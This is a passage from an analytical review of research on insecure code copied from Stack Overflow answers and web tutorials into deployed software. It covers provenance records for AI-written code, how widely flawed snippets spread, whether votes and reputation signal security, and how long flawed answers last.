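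Two long files are very unlikely to be identical by chance, so matching file hashes suggest a shared source. But changing a single character changes a file's hash, so comparing hashes misses every edited copy. It also can't find a forum snippet inside a larger file.

### Recording what an AI model wrote

Tracing AI-written code means finding out which lines a model wrote and where the model got them. Most of the record-keeping that spread in 2025 and 2026 deals with the first question.

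The simplest record is a commit trailer, a labelled line at the end of the message that a programmer saves with a set of changes. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, by default adds a trailer naming Claude as a co-author. The Linux kernel project asks contributors to name any AI tool that helped them in an "Assisted-by" trailer. Trailers have much the same weakness as links to Stack Overflow. Programmers can remove them or switch them off, and code pasted from a chatbot's website never gets one automatically. A missing trailer therefore doesn't show that a person wrote the code. A trailer also applies to the whole set of changes, even if the model wrote four lines and a person wrote the other 300.

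Newer formats try to record where individual lines came from. Agent Trace, a draft that the company behind the Cursor code editor published in early 2026, lets a tool note which lines came from a person or a model, which model, and which conversation produced them. Git AI, an open-source program, keeps a similar record alongside a project's history. Both depend on coding tools to write the record as they work. They also have to track lines that people later move, edit or merge, and at some point a heavily edited line no longer has one author.

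None of this shows where the model got the code. GitHub Copilot's code-referencing feature comes closer. It compares a suggestion with public code on GitHub and, if it finds a match, shows the programmer where that code appears and under which licence. This is a form of clone detection and has the same limits. A match shows that similar code exists in a public project, but the model may have learned it elsewhere, and the feature can't find a forum post that isn't in its index.

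Code written by a language model usually has no single source. During training, the model slightly adjusts a very large number of internal values in response to each example, and it doesn't store the examples with a record of where they came from. A method as common as accepting every certificate probably appeared in the training data thousands of times, in posts, projects and tutorials that had copied from each other, and the model's version may draw a little on all of them. But models sometimes reproduce a long, distinctive passage almost word for word, and then a search may well find the original.

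When an AI agent opens a forum answer and adapts the code, there is a specific page to cite, and the agent's log may already contain the address. The programmer can keep that address with the code only if the tool passes it on.

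## How many deployed systems contain insecure forum code

Fischer and colleagues made the largest attempt to count forum code in released software. They searched 1,305,820 free Android apps from Google Play for security-related snippets from Stack Overflow, and found at least one insecure match in 196,403 of them, or 15%. Most of those apps matched the snippet that accepts every certificate, and the method used to match it is open to considerable doubt. Other researchers have searched open-source projects and reported smaller totals, sometimes with better evidence of copying.

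### How the Android search worked

The researchers collected every Stack Overflow post about Android up to March 2016, roughly two million questions and answers. They kept the code snippets that used a library for encryption, secure connections, certificates or logins. That left 3,834 distinct snippets, 2,474 from questions and 1,360 from answers.

Two reviewers read the 1,360 answer snippets and labelled 420 of them insecure, with a third settling disagreements. They were cautious about calling code insecure. For example, they counted a snippet as secure if it left the choice of encryption method to the developer. The researchers then used these snippets to train a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort new ones. It sorted snippets by the words and symbols they contained, without analysing what the code did, and marked 1,161 of the 3,834 snippets (about 30%)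 as insecure.

The researchers measured the classifier's errors by comparing its results with the reviewers' labels on snippets held back from training. In the best of five rounds, it caught 65 of 84 insecure snippets and wrongly flagged seven of 188 secure ones. About one in ten of its warnings was false, and it missed nearly a quarter of the insecure code. These rates apply only to snippets from answers. The researchers had left question snippets out of the training set because they expected them to be noisier, yet nearly all the matching apps matched a snippet from a question. This matters little for the certificate snippet, since an empty check is plainly insecure, but it matters more for the other snippets.

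The researchers converted the snippets and the compiled apps into a common form so they could compare them. The conversion failed for a third of the question snippets and 15% of the answer snippets, mostly because of broken syntax or stray text, and the search left those out. To match one of the remaining snippets, a method in an app needed a dependency graph at least 91% similar to the snippet's. It also had to contain both the same calls to security functions and all of the snippet's constants, such as fixed text and numbers. If a developer copied a snippet but replaced "AES" with the name of a safer mode, the copy therefore did not match.

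### One snippet in 180,388 apps

| What the app contained | Apps | Share of all apps |
|---|---|---|
| Any insecure snippet | 196,403 | 15.0% |
| The snippet that accepts every certificate | 180,388 | 13.8% |
| Any other insecure snippet | 43,941 | 3.4% |
| Any security-related snippet from an answer, secure or insecure | 40,786 | 3.1% |

The certificate snippet matched 180,388 apps, but some of these also matched another insecure snippet. Excluding the certificate snippet would therefore still leave 43,941 apps with an insecure match, as the third row shows. Only 16,015 apps, 1.2% of all apps analyzed, matched an insecure snippet but not the certificate one.

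The usual comparison of dependency graphs could not work for the certificate snippet, because an empty method has an empty graph. Instead, the researchers counted any empty method in an app as a match if it was named `checkServerTrusted` or had one of the two other method names that belong to a TrustManager. Java requires those names, so even a developer who had never visited Stack Overflow would have produced a match by switching off the check this way. The rule reliably finds disabled certificate checks, but it doesn't show whether they were copied.

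Some of the developers may not have written or copied the code themselves, because apps often include ready-made libraries. One popular library with an empty TrustManager would put that code into thousands of apps. Fischer and colleagues did not count library code separately.

The snippet also came from a question, and the person who asked may have taken it from somewhere else. Answers could still have spread the technique, because the reviewers found an empty TrustManager in 156 of the answer snippets they labelled. A developer could have learned it from any of those and still ended up with code that matched the question more closely.

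These numbers are also old. The researchers downloaded the 180,388 apps between October 2015 and May 2016, the month Google Play began blocking unsafe TrustManagers, so the policy could not have had much effect on the sample. Later tests by Oltrogge and colleagues showed that the flaw persisted.

### Apps that matched secure snippets

Fischer and colleagues contrast the 196,403 apps with insecure code with 73,839 that contained secure snippets of security-related code. The second number is hard to reconcile with their breakdown by type of security code, where the counts of apps with secure snippets add up to only 28,718, even if no app is counted twice. Insecure matches were far more common whichever number is right, mainly because of certificates.

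For secure connections, 183,268 apps matched an insecure snippet and 441 matched a secure one. An app that checks certificates properly can normally rely on Android's built-in check, which needs no snippet, so the 441 apps are not the only ones that got this right, and the ratio is weak evidence of the quality of the forum's advice. For encryption with a single secret key, where every developer has to write some code, the two groups were nearly equal, with 21,239 apps matching an insecure snippet and 19,452 a secure one. The most common insecure match here was AES in ECB mode, in 18,000 apps. For hash functions such as SHA-1, 14 apps matched an insecure snippet and 4,012 a secure one.

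Insecure random number code provides some of the better evidence of copying. Encryption keys have to be unpredictable, and a program can make them predictable by giving its random number generator a fixed starting value, called a seed. All the insecure snippets of this type that the reviewers labelled used fixed text as the seed, in one case "this is a key", and an app had to contain the same text to match. Two programmers are much less likely to invent the same phrase than to leave the same method empty. The search found insecure random number code in 8,228 apps, and 7,991 of them matched an answer. In at least some of these matches, the code in the app and the answer probably shares a source, though that source could be something other than the answer.

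### C++ files that link to a flawed answer

A link to the forum answer in the code is even better evidence. *An Empirical Study of C++ Vulnerabilities in Crowd-Sourced Code Examples* (Verdi, Sami and colleagues, 2019) started from GitHub files that cited C++ answers on Stack Overflow. Those answers contained 72,483 snippets, counting every old version, but most were exact duplicates. Removing the duplicates left 2,056 different snippets from 1,325 answers.

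Three reviewers with training in secure C++ read all 2,056 snippets and set aside 498 that might be vulnerable. After a second reading and a group discussion, 99 snippets from 69 answers remained, which is why later papers give either number. The work took 868 hours. Before the discussion, the reviewers' agreement was 0.26 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Even trained people often disagree about whether a short piece of code is vulnerable.

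Verdi and colleagues found 2,859 GitHub files that link to one of the 69 answers. Jallow and colleagues overstate this result when they cite it as vulnerable snippets in more than 2,850 projects, because a file can link to an answer without containing the flawed lines. Verdi and colleagues searched the files for sequences of distinctive words from the vulnerable code and found 287 (10%) that seemed to contain it. Programmers had already corrected the flaw in 34 of these, which left 253. The gap between links and flawed code was widest for loops that might never end. The search found that flaw in only four of the 1,539 files that linked to an answer containing it.

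The researchers checked their search by hand on 296 files and report that it was right 79% of the time. But their figures for this check are inconsistent. The results for their own method imply that 252 of the files were vulnerable, while the results for a cruder method tested on the same files imply that only 76 were. The figure of 287 is therefore best read as approximate.

Many of the flaws were mild. The most common category was "bad coding practices", which covers weaknesses that may not be dangerous by themselves. For example, one snippet generates a random string of letters and digits without setting a seed, so the program produces the same strings every time it starts. This is serious if the program uses the strings as passwords, but probably harmless if it uses them to name temporary files.

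Verdi and colleagues reported 174 problems to the projects and received 15 replies. Nobody who replied disputed that the code was flawed, but only two said they had fixed it. Eight decided to keep the code, arguing that it would not be exposed online and so an attacker could not exploit it. One respondent explained that the code was part of a speed test. Verdi and colleagues consider it dangerous to assume that the code will stay offline, because somebody may later reuse it in a program that does face the internet. That is a reasonable concern about future programs, but the maintainers may well have been right about their own.

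### Flaws that forum users had already corrected

Instead of asking reviewers to judge every snippet, Hong, Woo and Lee (2021), in *Dicos*, looked for answers that someone had edited to fix a security problem. Their program, also called Dicos, compared the oldest and newest versions of each answer and looked for three signs of a security fix:

- The edit removed or changed a call to a function that programmers often misuse, such as one that copies text without checking its length.
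- It changed the conditions that decide which lines run, for instance by adding a check for missing data.
- The new text or comments used words associated with security fixes.

The program treated the old version of an answer as insecure if at least two of these signs were present. It flagged 12,458 of 668,520 edited answers about C, C++ and Android. The researchers report that 91% of the flagged answers they checked were insecure, but they checked every answer with all three signs, where the program was most accurate. In a random sample of answers with two signs, 81% were insecure. Since 11,670 of the flagged answers had only two signs, the true rate across all flagged answers is probably a little over 80%.

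Hong and colleagues then searched the 2,000 most popular C and C++ projects on GitHub as of May 2021, using a clone detector and checking its results by hand. They found insecure snippets in 151 projects, about 8%. These matches involved only 27 different snippets, so even here, most flawed answers did not turn up in the projects searched.

One of the 27 removes spaces from the beginning and end of text. It passes each character to a standard function, `isspace`, which expects a non-negative number, but accented letters and some other characters can have negative values on many computers. The C language doesn't define what happens then, so the function may give the right answer, give a wrong one or crash. If the text was all spaces, the old version could also look for a character before the beginning of the text. Forum users noticed both problems, and the person who wrote the answer corrected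 them.

Three popular projects still had the old code, including the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs on billions of devices. The kernel's developers replied that they already handled the problem in a different file. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could not trigger some of the flaws they found in other projects either. Most of the developers they contacted had not yet confirmed the reports.

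Jallow and colleagues also looked for code that forum users had since corrected, but in four programming languages and with stricter rules about dates and length. Of 11,479 popular projects, 43 (about 0.4%) were missing a fix. In 38 of the 43, the fault was a recognised security weakness, while the others had only ordinary bugs.

The two studies aren't directly comparable because Hong and colleagues counted many more kinds of fault and don't report checking whether the project or the forum had the code first. Still, the difference between 8% and 0.4% shows that the share of affected projects depends heavily on what researchers count. In the smaller set of reports, maintainers of 33 of the 43 projects supplied a fix. That doesn't prove an attacker could have used the flaws, since maintainers may correct harmless code too.

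### PHP code from web tutorials

The same problem exists outside forums. Unruh, Shastry and colleagues (2017), in *Leveraging Flawed Tutorials for Seeding Large-Scale Web Vulnerability Discovery*, searched Google for phrases such as "mysql tutorial" and read the first five results for each of six searches. Nine of the 30 tutorials had a security flaw. Six of them allowed SQL injection, in which an attacker changes the commands a website sends to its database. One tutorial contained code like this, in the web programming language PHP:

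```php
$sql = "SELECT COUNT(*) FROM user WHERE userid = '$_POST[newid]'";
$result = mysql_query($sql);
```

The first line inserts whatever the visitor typed into a database query, and the second sends the query. The visitor is supposed to type a name, but an attacker can type `x' OR '1'='1`, which ends the quoted text early and adds a condition that is always true, so the query counts every user. In other queries, the same trick can expose private records.

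Unruh and colleagues turned each flawed piece of code into a template that ignored names and text but kept the structure, including which value went into which function. They searched 64,415 PHP projects on GitHub and found 820 matches, then read these by hand and found that 117 were vulnerable. The rest included harmless code with the same structure, such as lines that built a query from a value no visitor could control.

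Code that resembles a tutorial's isn't necessarily copied from it. One template for SQL injection also matched a path traversal flaw, because both mistakes insert a visitor's text into a string and pass the string to a function. The researchers could identify only eight of the 117 flaws as copies of tutorial code, all from one tutorial on the first page of Google's results. Eight copies in more than 64,000 projects is thin evidence for the "substantial, if not causal" link they describe between tutorials and vulnerabilities. Their method misses copies in which the programmer inserted an extra line, so the true number may be higher.

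The flaws were also concentrated in obscure software. Projects with three stars or fewer contained 80 of them, including all eight replicas, while the 6,314 projects with at least ten stars contained two. The researchers read the more popular projects and found that many used newer database functions that prevent this kind of attack.

### From a match to an attack

A match means that a program contains code resembling a known snippet. A flaw is exploitable if an attacker can use it in that program, and it is deployed if someone runs the program where an attacker can reach it. One of the C++ snippets that Verdi and colleagues rated vulnerable is a function that runs a line of text as a system command. Any project that contains this function is a match. An outsider can't exploit it if the project only passes it the fixed command `date`. If the project passes it text from a web form, a visitor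 could run any command once the program is running on a server.

A sceptic can object that developers made the same mistakes without copying them from a forum, that the flaws do no harm in the programs that contain them, or that nobody runs the software.

When a mistake is common, a forum post and an app can easily share it by chance, so the case for independent mistakes is strong. Firouzi and Ghafari (2024), in *Time to Separate from StackOverflow and Match with ChatGPT for Encryption*, examined 3,426 Stack Overflow posts about encryption in Java and found at least one broken security rule in 92% of them. Their rules were strict; for example, they counted every use of CBC mode as a violation, which Fischer and colleagues did not. They also cite earlier research in which 85% of 489 open-source Java projects misused encryption functions. The 85% figure is also compatible with widespread copying,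 because nobody knows how many of those projects took their code from the forum.

Fischer and colleagues answer this objection partly by pointing out that insecure snippets with more views matched more apps, as they would if developers were copying them. But a common programming problem both attracts more readers and gives more people a chance to make the same mistake, so the pattern would probably appear without any copying. The links that Verdi and colleagues used are much better evidence of copying, as are the eight tutorial replicas and the shared seeds. Jallow and colleagues rule out projects that had the code before it appeared on the forum, but a third source could still have supplied both the projects and the forum.

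The Android search provides the strongest evidence of deployment. Every app in it was available for the public to install, and the apps with insecure matches included 14,944 for business, 4,243 for finance and 2,000 for medicine. The matching code also had to appear in the app's call graph, a map of which methods call which others, so it was less likely to be leftover code that never ran. GitHub projects are weaker evidence because they include experiments and homework as well as products. Hong and colleagues and Jallow and colleagues reduced this problem by choosing popular projects, but a project's popularity doesn't show that its flawed code is in use.

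The best test of exploitability is to attack the program. Akhoundali and colleagues attacked the 1,756 file servers, though only on their own machine. Unruh and colleagues confirmed their 117 flaws by reading the code, which is more convincing than a match alone but can overlook a protection elsewhere in the program, like the one in the Linux kernel. Fischer and colleagues didn't attack the apps they matched. They relied on Fahl and colleagues, who had earlier broken into apps with the same certificate flaw, so the danger is well established for that snippet and less certain for the others.

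The counts could also be too low. Fischer and colleagues searched only free apps and did not try to recognise deliberately scrambled code. None of these studies looked at software that companies keep on their own servers, where a copied snippet might handle far more sensitive data than it would in a hobby project on GitHub.

Recent evidence is scarce. The search by Akhoundali and colleagues, published in 2025, covered only one type of flaw, and nobody appears to have repeated the Google Play search since programmers widely adopted AI assistants. The percentages below describe software from about 2015 to the early 2020s and measure different things.

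| Study | Software searched | Share affected | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fischer and colleagues | 1,305,820 free Android apps | 15.0%, or 3.4% without the certificate snippet | Any disabled certificate check counts as a match, copied or not |
| Verdi and colleagues | 2,859 GitHub files that link to a flawed C++ answer | 10% seemed to contain the flaw, and 9% still did | Includes only copies with a link, and many flaws are mild |
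| Hong and colleagues | 2,000 popular C and C++ projects | About 8% | Attackers may be unable to trigger some of the flaws |
| Jallow and colleagues | 11,479 popular projects in four languages | 0.4% | Misses flaws that nobody has corrected on the forum |
| Unruh and colleagues | 64,415 PHP projects | At most 0.2% | Only eight of the 117 flaws were replicas of tutorial code |

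## What votes, acceptance and reputation say about security

A reader who can't judge the code in an answer must rely mostly on its score, the acceptance mark, the author's reputation and the number of views. These signals would help if secure answers tended to score higher or come from users with higher reputation, even though Stack Overflow didn't design them to measure security. Several research groups have checked this by classifying answers as secure or insecure and comparing the two groups.

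### Scores and views

Chen, Fischer and colleagues (2019), in *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?*, started with 25,855 Java snippets that seemed to use security libraries. That was too many to read, so they ran a clone detector and kept only code that appeared at least twice on Stack Overflow, which left 2,657 groups of similar snippets. They read all 8,690 snippets in these groups and discarded the groups unrelated to security. Of the 953 groups that remained, 587 contained only secure code, 326 only insecure code and 40 a mixture. The snippets came from 1,429 answers. They counted an answer as insecure if it contained any insecure snippet, which made 785 answers secure and 644 (45%) insecure.

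| Average | Secure answers | Insecure answers | Result of a rank test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 5 | 14 | No detectable difference |
| Views of the page | 18,713 | 36,580 | Detectable but negligible |
| Comments | 2 | 3 | Detectable but negligible |
| Users who bookmarked the question | 8 | 15 | No detectable difference |
| Author's reputation | 18,654 | 14,678 | Detectable but negligible |

On average, insecure answers score almost three times as high as secure ones, which is how the paper's abstract presents the result. The rank test in the last column gives a different impression because it considers only which of two scores is higher, not by how much. Suppose five secure answers score 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, and five insecure ones score 2, 3, 5, 6 and 54. The averages are 5 and 14, as in the study, and the answer that scored 54 accounts for the whole difference. But if a reader compares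 each secure answer with each insecure one, the secure answer scores higher in 12 pairs, lower in 10 and the same in three.

Something similar probably happened in the real data. The test gave a p-value of 0.97, which means the scores ranked almost exactly as they would if security made no difference. Some insecure answers are extremely popular, but a typical insecure answer scores about the same as a typical secure one. A reader who always picked the higher-scored answer would therefore get a secure one about as often as a reader who picked at random.

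The difference in views is real but small. If someone picked one secure and one insecure answer at random, the insecure one would be on the more viewed page roughly 55% of the time. Views are also counted for the whole page, so a secure answer's count includes visitors who came for an insecure answer above it.

The balance of secure and insecure answers varied by topic. For secure connections, which included help with certificate errors, 355 of 505 answers were insecure, though one of the researchers' rules was strict and counted a snippet as insecure if it requested "TLS" without naming a version. For random numbers, insecure answers scored much higher than secure ones even in the rank test, but that category contained only about 30 answers.

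Readers may also trust code because they keep seeing it. Chen and colleagues found that insecure snippets appeared slightly more often than secure ones, with an average of 3.8 copies per group against 3.0. The largest insecure group had 32 versions of the code that accepts every certificate. The people asking had accepted 13 of those answers. One answer told readers not to use the code in production, six had a comment about the vulnerability, and the other 25 gave no hint of a problem.

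The researchers kept only duplicated code, and the answers containing it had more views than those they left out. The results therefore describe the Java security code that readers are most likely to encounter, and may not hold for rarer code or other languages.

### Answers that carry a warning

In their 2017 study of Android apps, Fischer and colleagues also compared scores, using snippets that matched code in the apps. They separated insecure answers with a warning comment from those without one.

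| Answers | Average score | Average views |
|---|---|---|
| Secure | 4.8 | 4,341 |
| Insecure | 4.4 | 8,117 |
| Insecure, with a warning | 15.5 | 16,534 |
| Insecure, without a warning | 6.2 | 10,001 |

The secure answers scored only 0.4 points higher than the insecure ones, a difference too small to be of practical use. Surprisingly, answers with a warning scored far higher than answers without one.

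These numbers are inconsistent. Every insecure answer either has a warning or doesn't, so the average score for all insecure answers must lie between the averages for those two groups, but the overall average of 4.4 is lower than both 15.5 and 6.2. The views for answers have the same problem, as do the scores and views for questions, so the rows can't cover the same posts. The paper doesn't give the number of posts in each row or test whether the differences could be due to chance. A few very popular answers could also have raised the average of 15.5, as they did in the Java study.

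The evidence still supports a weaker finding, that an answer can have a high score despite a warning. Warnings weren't associated with less copying either. Fischer and colleagues report that insecure snippets with warnings matched more apps than those without, and that higher-scoring snippets also matched more apps. The average answer score was 7.2 for the quarter of snippets with the most matches and 6.4 for the quarter with the fewest.

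A popular question attracts more readers, who may vote, copy the code or know enough to object to it. Popularity could therefore produce high scores, many copies and a warning without any of them causing the others, so the pattern doesn't show that warnings attract votes or encourage copying. Answers with warnings had about 1.7 times as many views as those without, which supports this explanation. Their scores were 2.5 times as high, so views may not explain the whole difference, but there is no reason to expect votes to rise in exact proportion to views.

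The study also looked at each post only once, in 2016, so many of the votes and copies may have come before the warning. To measure the effect of a warning, researchers would have to follow the same answers and compare the rate of voting before and after someone objected, which neither study did.

A warning has little direct effect on an answer's score. Its writer can also downvote the answer, but only once, which would lower a score of 15 to 14. Earlier upvotes still count, even if those voters would now think differently. Fischer and colleagues found no warning that a later commenter had disputed, so the high scores don't seem to reflect open disagreement about security. Most voters may never have read the comments, or may have cared only whether the code worked.

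### Accepted answers

Acceptance was no better a guide to security than the score. In the Java study, askers had accepted 297 of the 785 secure answers (38%) and 239 of the 644 insecure ones (37%). Insecure answers made up 45% of the accepted answers, the same share as in the whole sample.

Hong and colleagues also found little difference between accepted answers and others. Their program, Dicos, looks for signs of a security fix in an answer's edit history. It flagged 1.67% of accepted answers and 1.99% of the others. When Jallow and Bugiel ran Dicos on newer data, it flagged 7.72% of accepted answers and 6.61% of the others, which would make accepted answers slightly less secure.

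The second comparison is weak evidence. Jallow and Bugiel checked 1,788 of the flagged answers by hand, and only 194, or 11%, were insecure. With so many false alarms, a difference of one percentage point may show only that accepted answers are more likely to be flagged wrongly, for instance because people edit them differently. The percentages are also inconsistent with the paper's total. Dicos flagged 30,343 of 1,046,052 answers, or 2.9%, which can't be the overall rate if both groups are above 6%. The original comparison has neither problem, but it covers only answers that someone had edited.

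Firouzi and Ghafari found worse results for encryption in Java. They read 400 posts, of which 251 had an accepted answer, and by their strict rules only 32 of those answers were free of security violations. Of the 17 posts that asked directly about security, only two received an accepted answer without a violation.

### The author's reputation

Reputation is a more plausible guide, because experienced programmers might know more about security. The Java study's data provide some support for this. Stack Overflow calls users with at least 20,000 points trusted users, and 71 of their 208 answers (34%) were insecure. (The paper's introduction gives 26 of 72, or 36%.) The paper's totals imply that 573 of the 1,221 answers by everyone else (47%) were insecure. Chen and colleagues still conclude that readers can't rely on reputation, citing the trusted users' insecure answers.

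Choosing a trusted user's answer would therefore have lowered the risk, but still left a one-in-three chance of getting insecure code. Trusted users may also have answered questions on safer topics. Among answers about secure connections, the riskiest topic, users who posted insecure answers had a slightly higher average reputation than those who posted secure ones, though the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

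Rahman and colleagues found no significant difference in reputation between users who had posted Python answers containing commands that programmers often use insecurely and users who had not. They adjusted for account age because older accounts have had more time to collect points. Jallow and Bugiel repeated the analysis on newer data and also found no significant difference, although the p-value they print, 6.2, must be a misprint because a p-value can't exceed 1. The measured effect was close to zero in both analyses.

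Zhang and colleagues reported that active users and users with a higher reputation posted C and C++ code with fewer weaknesses. In the replication, reputation had an extremely small effect and activity had a weak one. The number of code versions a user had contributed explained only 3.6% of the variation in how often that user's code had a weakness.

Even that small effect may not mean that practice helps. The replication's calculation seems to include only users who had posted at least one piece of weak code, because the number of users is the same. A user in that group who has posted only one version must have a weakness rate of 100%, while someone who has posted 50 can have a rate anywhere from 2% to 100%. The rate would therefore tend to fall with activity even if experience made no difference.

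The site awards badges for particular achievements, some of them in specific topics, but even a badge in a security topic doesn't guarantee that a user's advice is secure. Firouzi and Ghafari found that 15 users with such a badge had contributed to 90 violations in 84 posts. They don't say how many answers without violations the same users wrote, so we can't tell from this count whether badge holders are better or worse than anyone else.

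Part of the problem is that users earn the same ten reputation points for each upvote whether their answer is about encryption or the colour of a button. One user in the Java study, an Android expert whose 17,700 points put them in the top 2%, had posted nine insecure snippets, two of which accepted every certificate. Chen and colleagues found no sign of bad intent in the user's profile. Another user, with 27,700 points, gave one person code for ECB and another person code for a safer encryption mode, as each had requested, without mentioning that ECB is weak.

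The points also encourage people to answer as many questions as possible, and pasting in an old answer is a quick way to do that. In the Java study, 109 users had reused their own code this way. The researchers examined 103 pairs of these repeated answers and found that 46 did not directly answer the question.

### Why votes miss security flaws

Chen and colleagues suggest that insecure answers win votes because they are simple and they work. A secure fix for a certificate error can require more complicated code, which gives a hurried programmer more chances to make a mistake. Someone who tries both fixes may well vote for the insecure one, and so may an AI agent that votes after running the code once.

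This is a reasonable explanation for the most popular insecure answers, but the researchers did not ask anyone why they had voted. It also can't explain the votes overall. If voters generally preferred insecure code, insecure answers would usually outscore secure ones, but the rank test found no such tendency. Votes seem to depend mostly on other things, such as whether the code works or how many people have the problem.

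The site's rules also make approval easier than criticism. A user needs 15 reputation points to vote a post up but 125 to vote one down, so a newcomer who spots a flaw can't lower the post's score.

Older answers also have the advantage of more time to collect votes. Insecure answers in the Java study were slightly older than secure ones, partly because some recommended methods that experts only later found to be broken. In one thread from 2011, the accepted answer for encrypting text used DES, an obsolete method with keys short enough to guess. Commenters pointed this out, and somebody posted a secure answer in 2013, after the first answer had been collecting votes for two years.

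In *The myopia of crowds*, Burghardt, Alsina and colleagues (2017) studied how people choose among competing answers, using millions of votes from 250 Stack Exchange communities. Voters favoured answers near the top of the list and answers that took up more of the screen. They were also more likely to vote for the same answer after the asker had accepted it than before. These effects grew with the number of answers, and the questions with the most answers also tended to have the most views.

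An answer's age and posting order mattered little in that analysis, which suggests voters don't prefer answers just for being early. An early answer more likely benefits by gaining a few votes before it has much competition. The site lists answers by score by default, so those votes move it up the page, where more people see it and vote for it.

### Whether votes attract more votes

An answer's high score may lead more people to vote for it, which researchers call herding. Herding is hard to detect in ordinary data because a good answer keeps getting votes even if later voters ignore the score. An experiment can separate the effect of the score from the effect of quality by adding votes to randomly chosen answers.

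Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, manipulated the ratings of 101,281 comments on a news discussion site over five months. A comment that started with an artificial positive vote was 32% more likely to get a positive vote from the next person who saw it, and its final rating was 25% higher on average. An artificial negative vote had no lasting effect, because other users voted the comment back up. If forum users behave the same way, a few early upvotes could keep an insecure answer ahead for years, while other users would soon cancel out a downvote from somebody who noticed the flaw.

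According to MIT News, positive votes in the experiment attracted more votes in discussions of politics, business, and culture and society. This herding did not appear in discussions of information technology, which is a serious reason to doubt that it happens on developer forums. Perhaps people rely less on others' opinions when they can test a claim themselves, as programmers can with code. But that test usually shows only whether the code works, so voters might still follow earlier votes when judging security.

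A later experiment on Reddit had different results. Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, gave 93,019 new posts a random upvote, a random downvote or neither. One upvote raised a post's final score by 11% on average, and one downvote lowered it by 5%. For comments, an upvote had no clear effect but a downvote cut the final score by 37%, so users did not correct unfair criticism as they had in the earlier experiment. The site that Muchnik and colleagues used ranked items by time, but Reddit ranks them by score, so a vote on Reddit changes how many people see an item as well as what they think of it. Stack Overflow is more like Reddit in this respect, which makes it more plausible that early downvotes could hold back a flawed answer.

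The closest evidence comes from three of Stack Overflow's sister sites, on English, mathematics and general computing. In *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms*, Dev, Karahalios and Sundaram (2019) could not control the votes, so they looked for something that changes an answer's early votes but not its quality, and chose how quickly and in what order people had posted their answers. They estimated that early votes did attract later ones, but that ordinary statistical methods had overstated this effect by a factor of about two and understated how much an answer gained from being near the top of the page.

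These estimates depend on the assumption that quick answers aren't better answers, which is doubtful because Burghardt and colleagues cite earlier research in which the first people to answer on Stack Overflow tended to have a higher reputation. Dev and colleagues found that an author's reputation points had little influence on votes, while gold badges, the rarest kind, had much more. According to Help Net Security's *Secure coding in Java*, a news report on an earlier study, correct security fixes sometimes went unnoticed simply because their authors had a low reputation. Voters may well favour established users, but a lack of points alone probably doesn't explain why those fixes went unnoticed.

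None of these studies examined whether herding affects secure and insecure answers differently, and there is no obvious reason why it should. If herding occurs on Stack Overflow, it would increase whatever lead an answer already had, which could help explain why a few insecure answers have very high scores while most don't.

Readers may pay less attention to votes and acceptance marks than expected. In an experiment by Van Der Linden, Williams and colleagues (2020), *The impact of surface features on choice of (in)secure answers*, 1,188 participants chose between answers. A more detailed explanation affected their choice, but neither the score nor the acceptance mark had a significant effect. In an experiment with 91 people, Figl (2025) found that comments inside the code affected how helpful an answer seemed, and that its score and position mattered less. On the real site, though, the score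 also decides which answer visitors see first, and someone in a hurry may not read the second.

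## How long flawed answers and their copies last

The lifetime of insecure code on a forum runs from when someone posts it until someone corrects or removes it. Each copy has a separate lifetime, which starts when a programmer pastes the code into a project and ends when someone changes or removes it there. Correcting the answer protects people who visit the page later, but it doesn't fix programs that already contain the old code.

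Volunteers decide how long a flawed answer lasts. Stack Overflow has no bug tracker for snippets, as Baltes and colleagues note, so a reader who finds a flaw has to edit the post, leave a comment or write a competing answer. *A Study of C/C++ Code Weaknesses on Stack Overflow* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes a case in which someone posted a command that would erase a computer's whole disk, and another user deleted it within four minutes. In another case, a commenter took five minutes to spot a buffer overflow, a flaw that lets a program write past the end of the memory available for a piece of data. The person who posted that answer took more than two months to fix it.

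### What happened to 11,748 weak snippets

Zhang and colleagues looked for such flaws in C and C++ answers from data released in December 2018. They kept the 646,716 snippets that had at least five lines and ran a static analysis tool called Cppcheck on every version of each. Cppcheck found a recognised type of weakness in 11,748 snippets. In 92.6% of these, the weakness was there from the first version. Nobody had ever edited 8,103 (69%) of the weak snippets.

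Of 3,645 edited snippets, 1,218 ended up with fewer weaknesses, 541 ended up with more, and the rest had as many as before. The researchers' conclusion that edits generally improve security is fair, but the 1,218 improved snippets make up only about a tenth of all the weak snippets. The share that improved rose from 30.1% after one edit to 41.8% after three or more. The share that got worse also rose, from 13.3% to 18.9%, so extra edits may simply have given the code more chances to change in either direction.

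Users can delete a snippet or replace it with a new one, so a snippet that nobody has edited may no longer be on the page. Of the 11,235 answers that had ever contained a weakness, 7,481 still had one in their latest version. Improved snippets can account for at most 1,218 of the other 3,754, so in most of those answers somebody had probably removed the weak code altogether. The researchers also checked 100 of Cppcheck's findings by hand and agreed with 85, so some of the unedited snippets had nothing to fix.

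Zhang and colleagues also suggested corrections, and forum users adopted 62.5% of them. Many flaws may therefore remain because nobody proposes a fix rather than because users reject one.

### Repeating the study on newer data

Jallow and Bugiel tested whether findings like these depend on when researchers collect their data. They reviewed 42 studies of the security or correctness of Stack Overflow code and repeated six with newer data. Four gave clearly different results, and the other two were both studies of Java security code by Fischer and colleagues. For C and C++, they reported that nobody had edited 80.6% of the weak snippets as of June 2022. Among the edited snippets, far fewer had improved than in the original study.

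| Edits to a weak snippet | Snippets, Zhang and colleagues | Improved | Snippets, Jallow and Bugiel | Improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8,103 | | 24,388 | |
| One | 2,369 | 714 (30.1%) | 4,391 | 136 (3.1%) |
| Two | 774 | 294 (38.0%) | 1,058 | 54 (5.1%) |
| Three or more | 502 | 210 (41.8%) | 417 | 31 (7.4%) |

Most of the apparent drop in how often edits improved security can't be a change over time. The data include every earlier version of each snippet, so an improvement made before December 2018 should still be there in 2022. Yet the number of snippets that had improved after three or more edits fell from 210 to 31, and even the number of weak snippets with that many edits fell. Deleted posts could explain a few of the missing cases but are unlikely to explain most of them.

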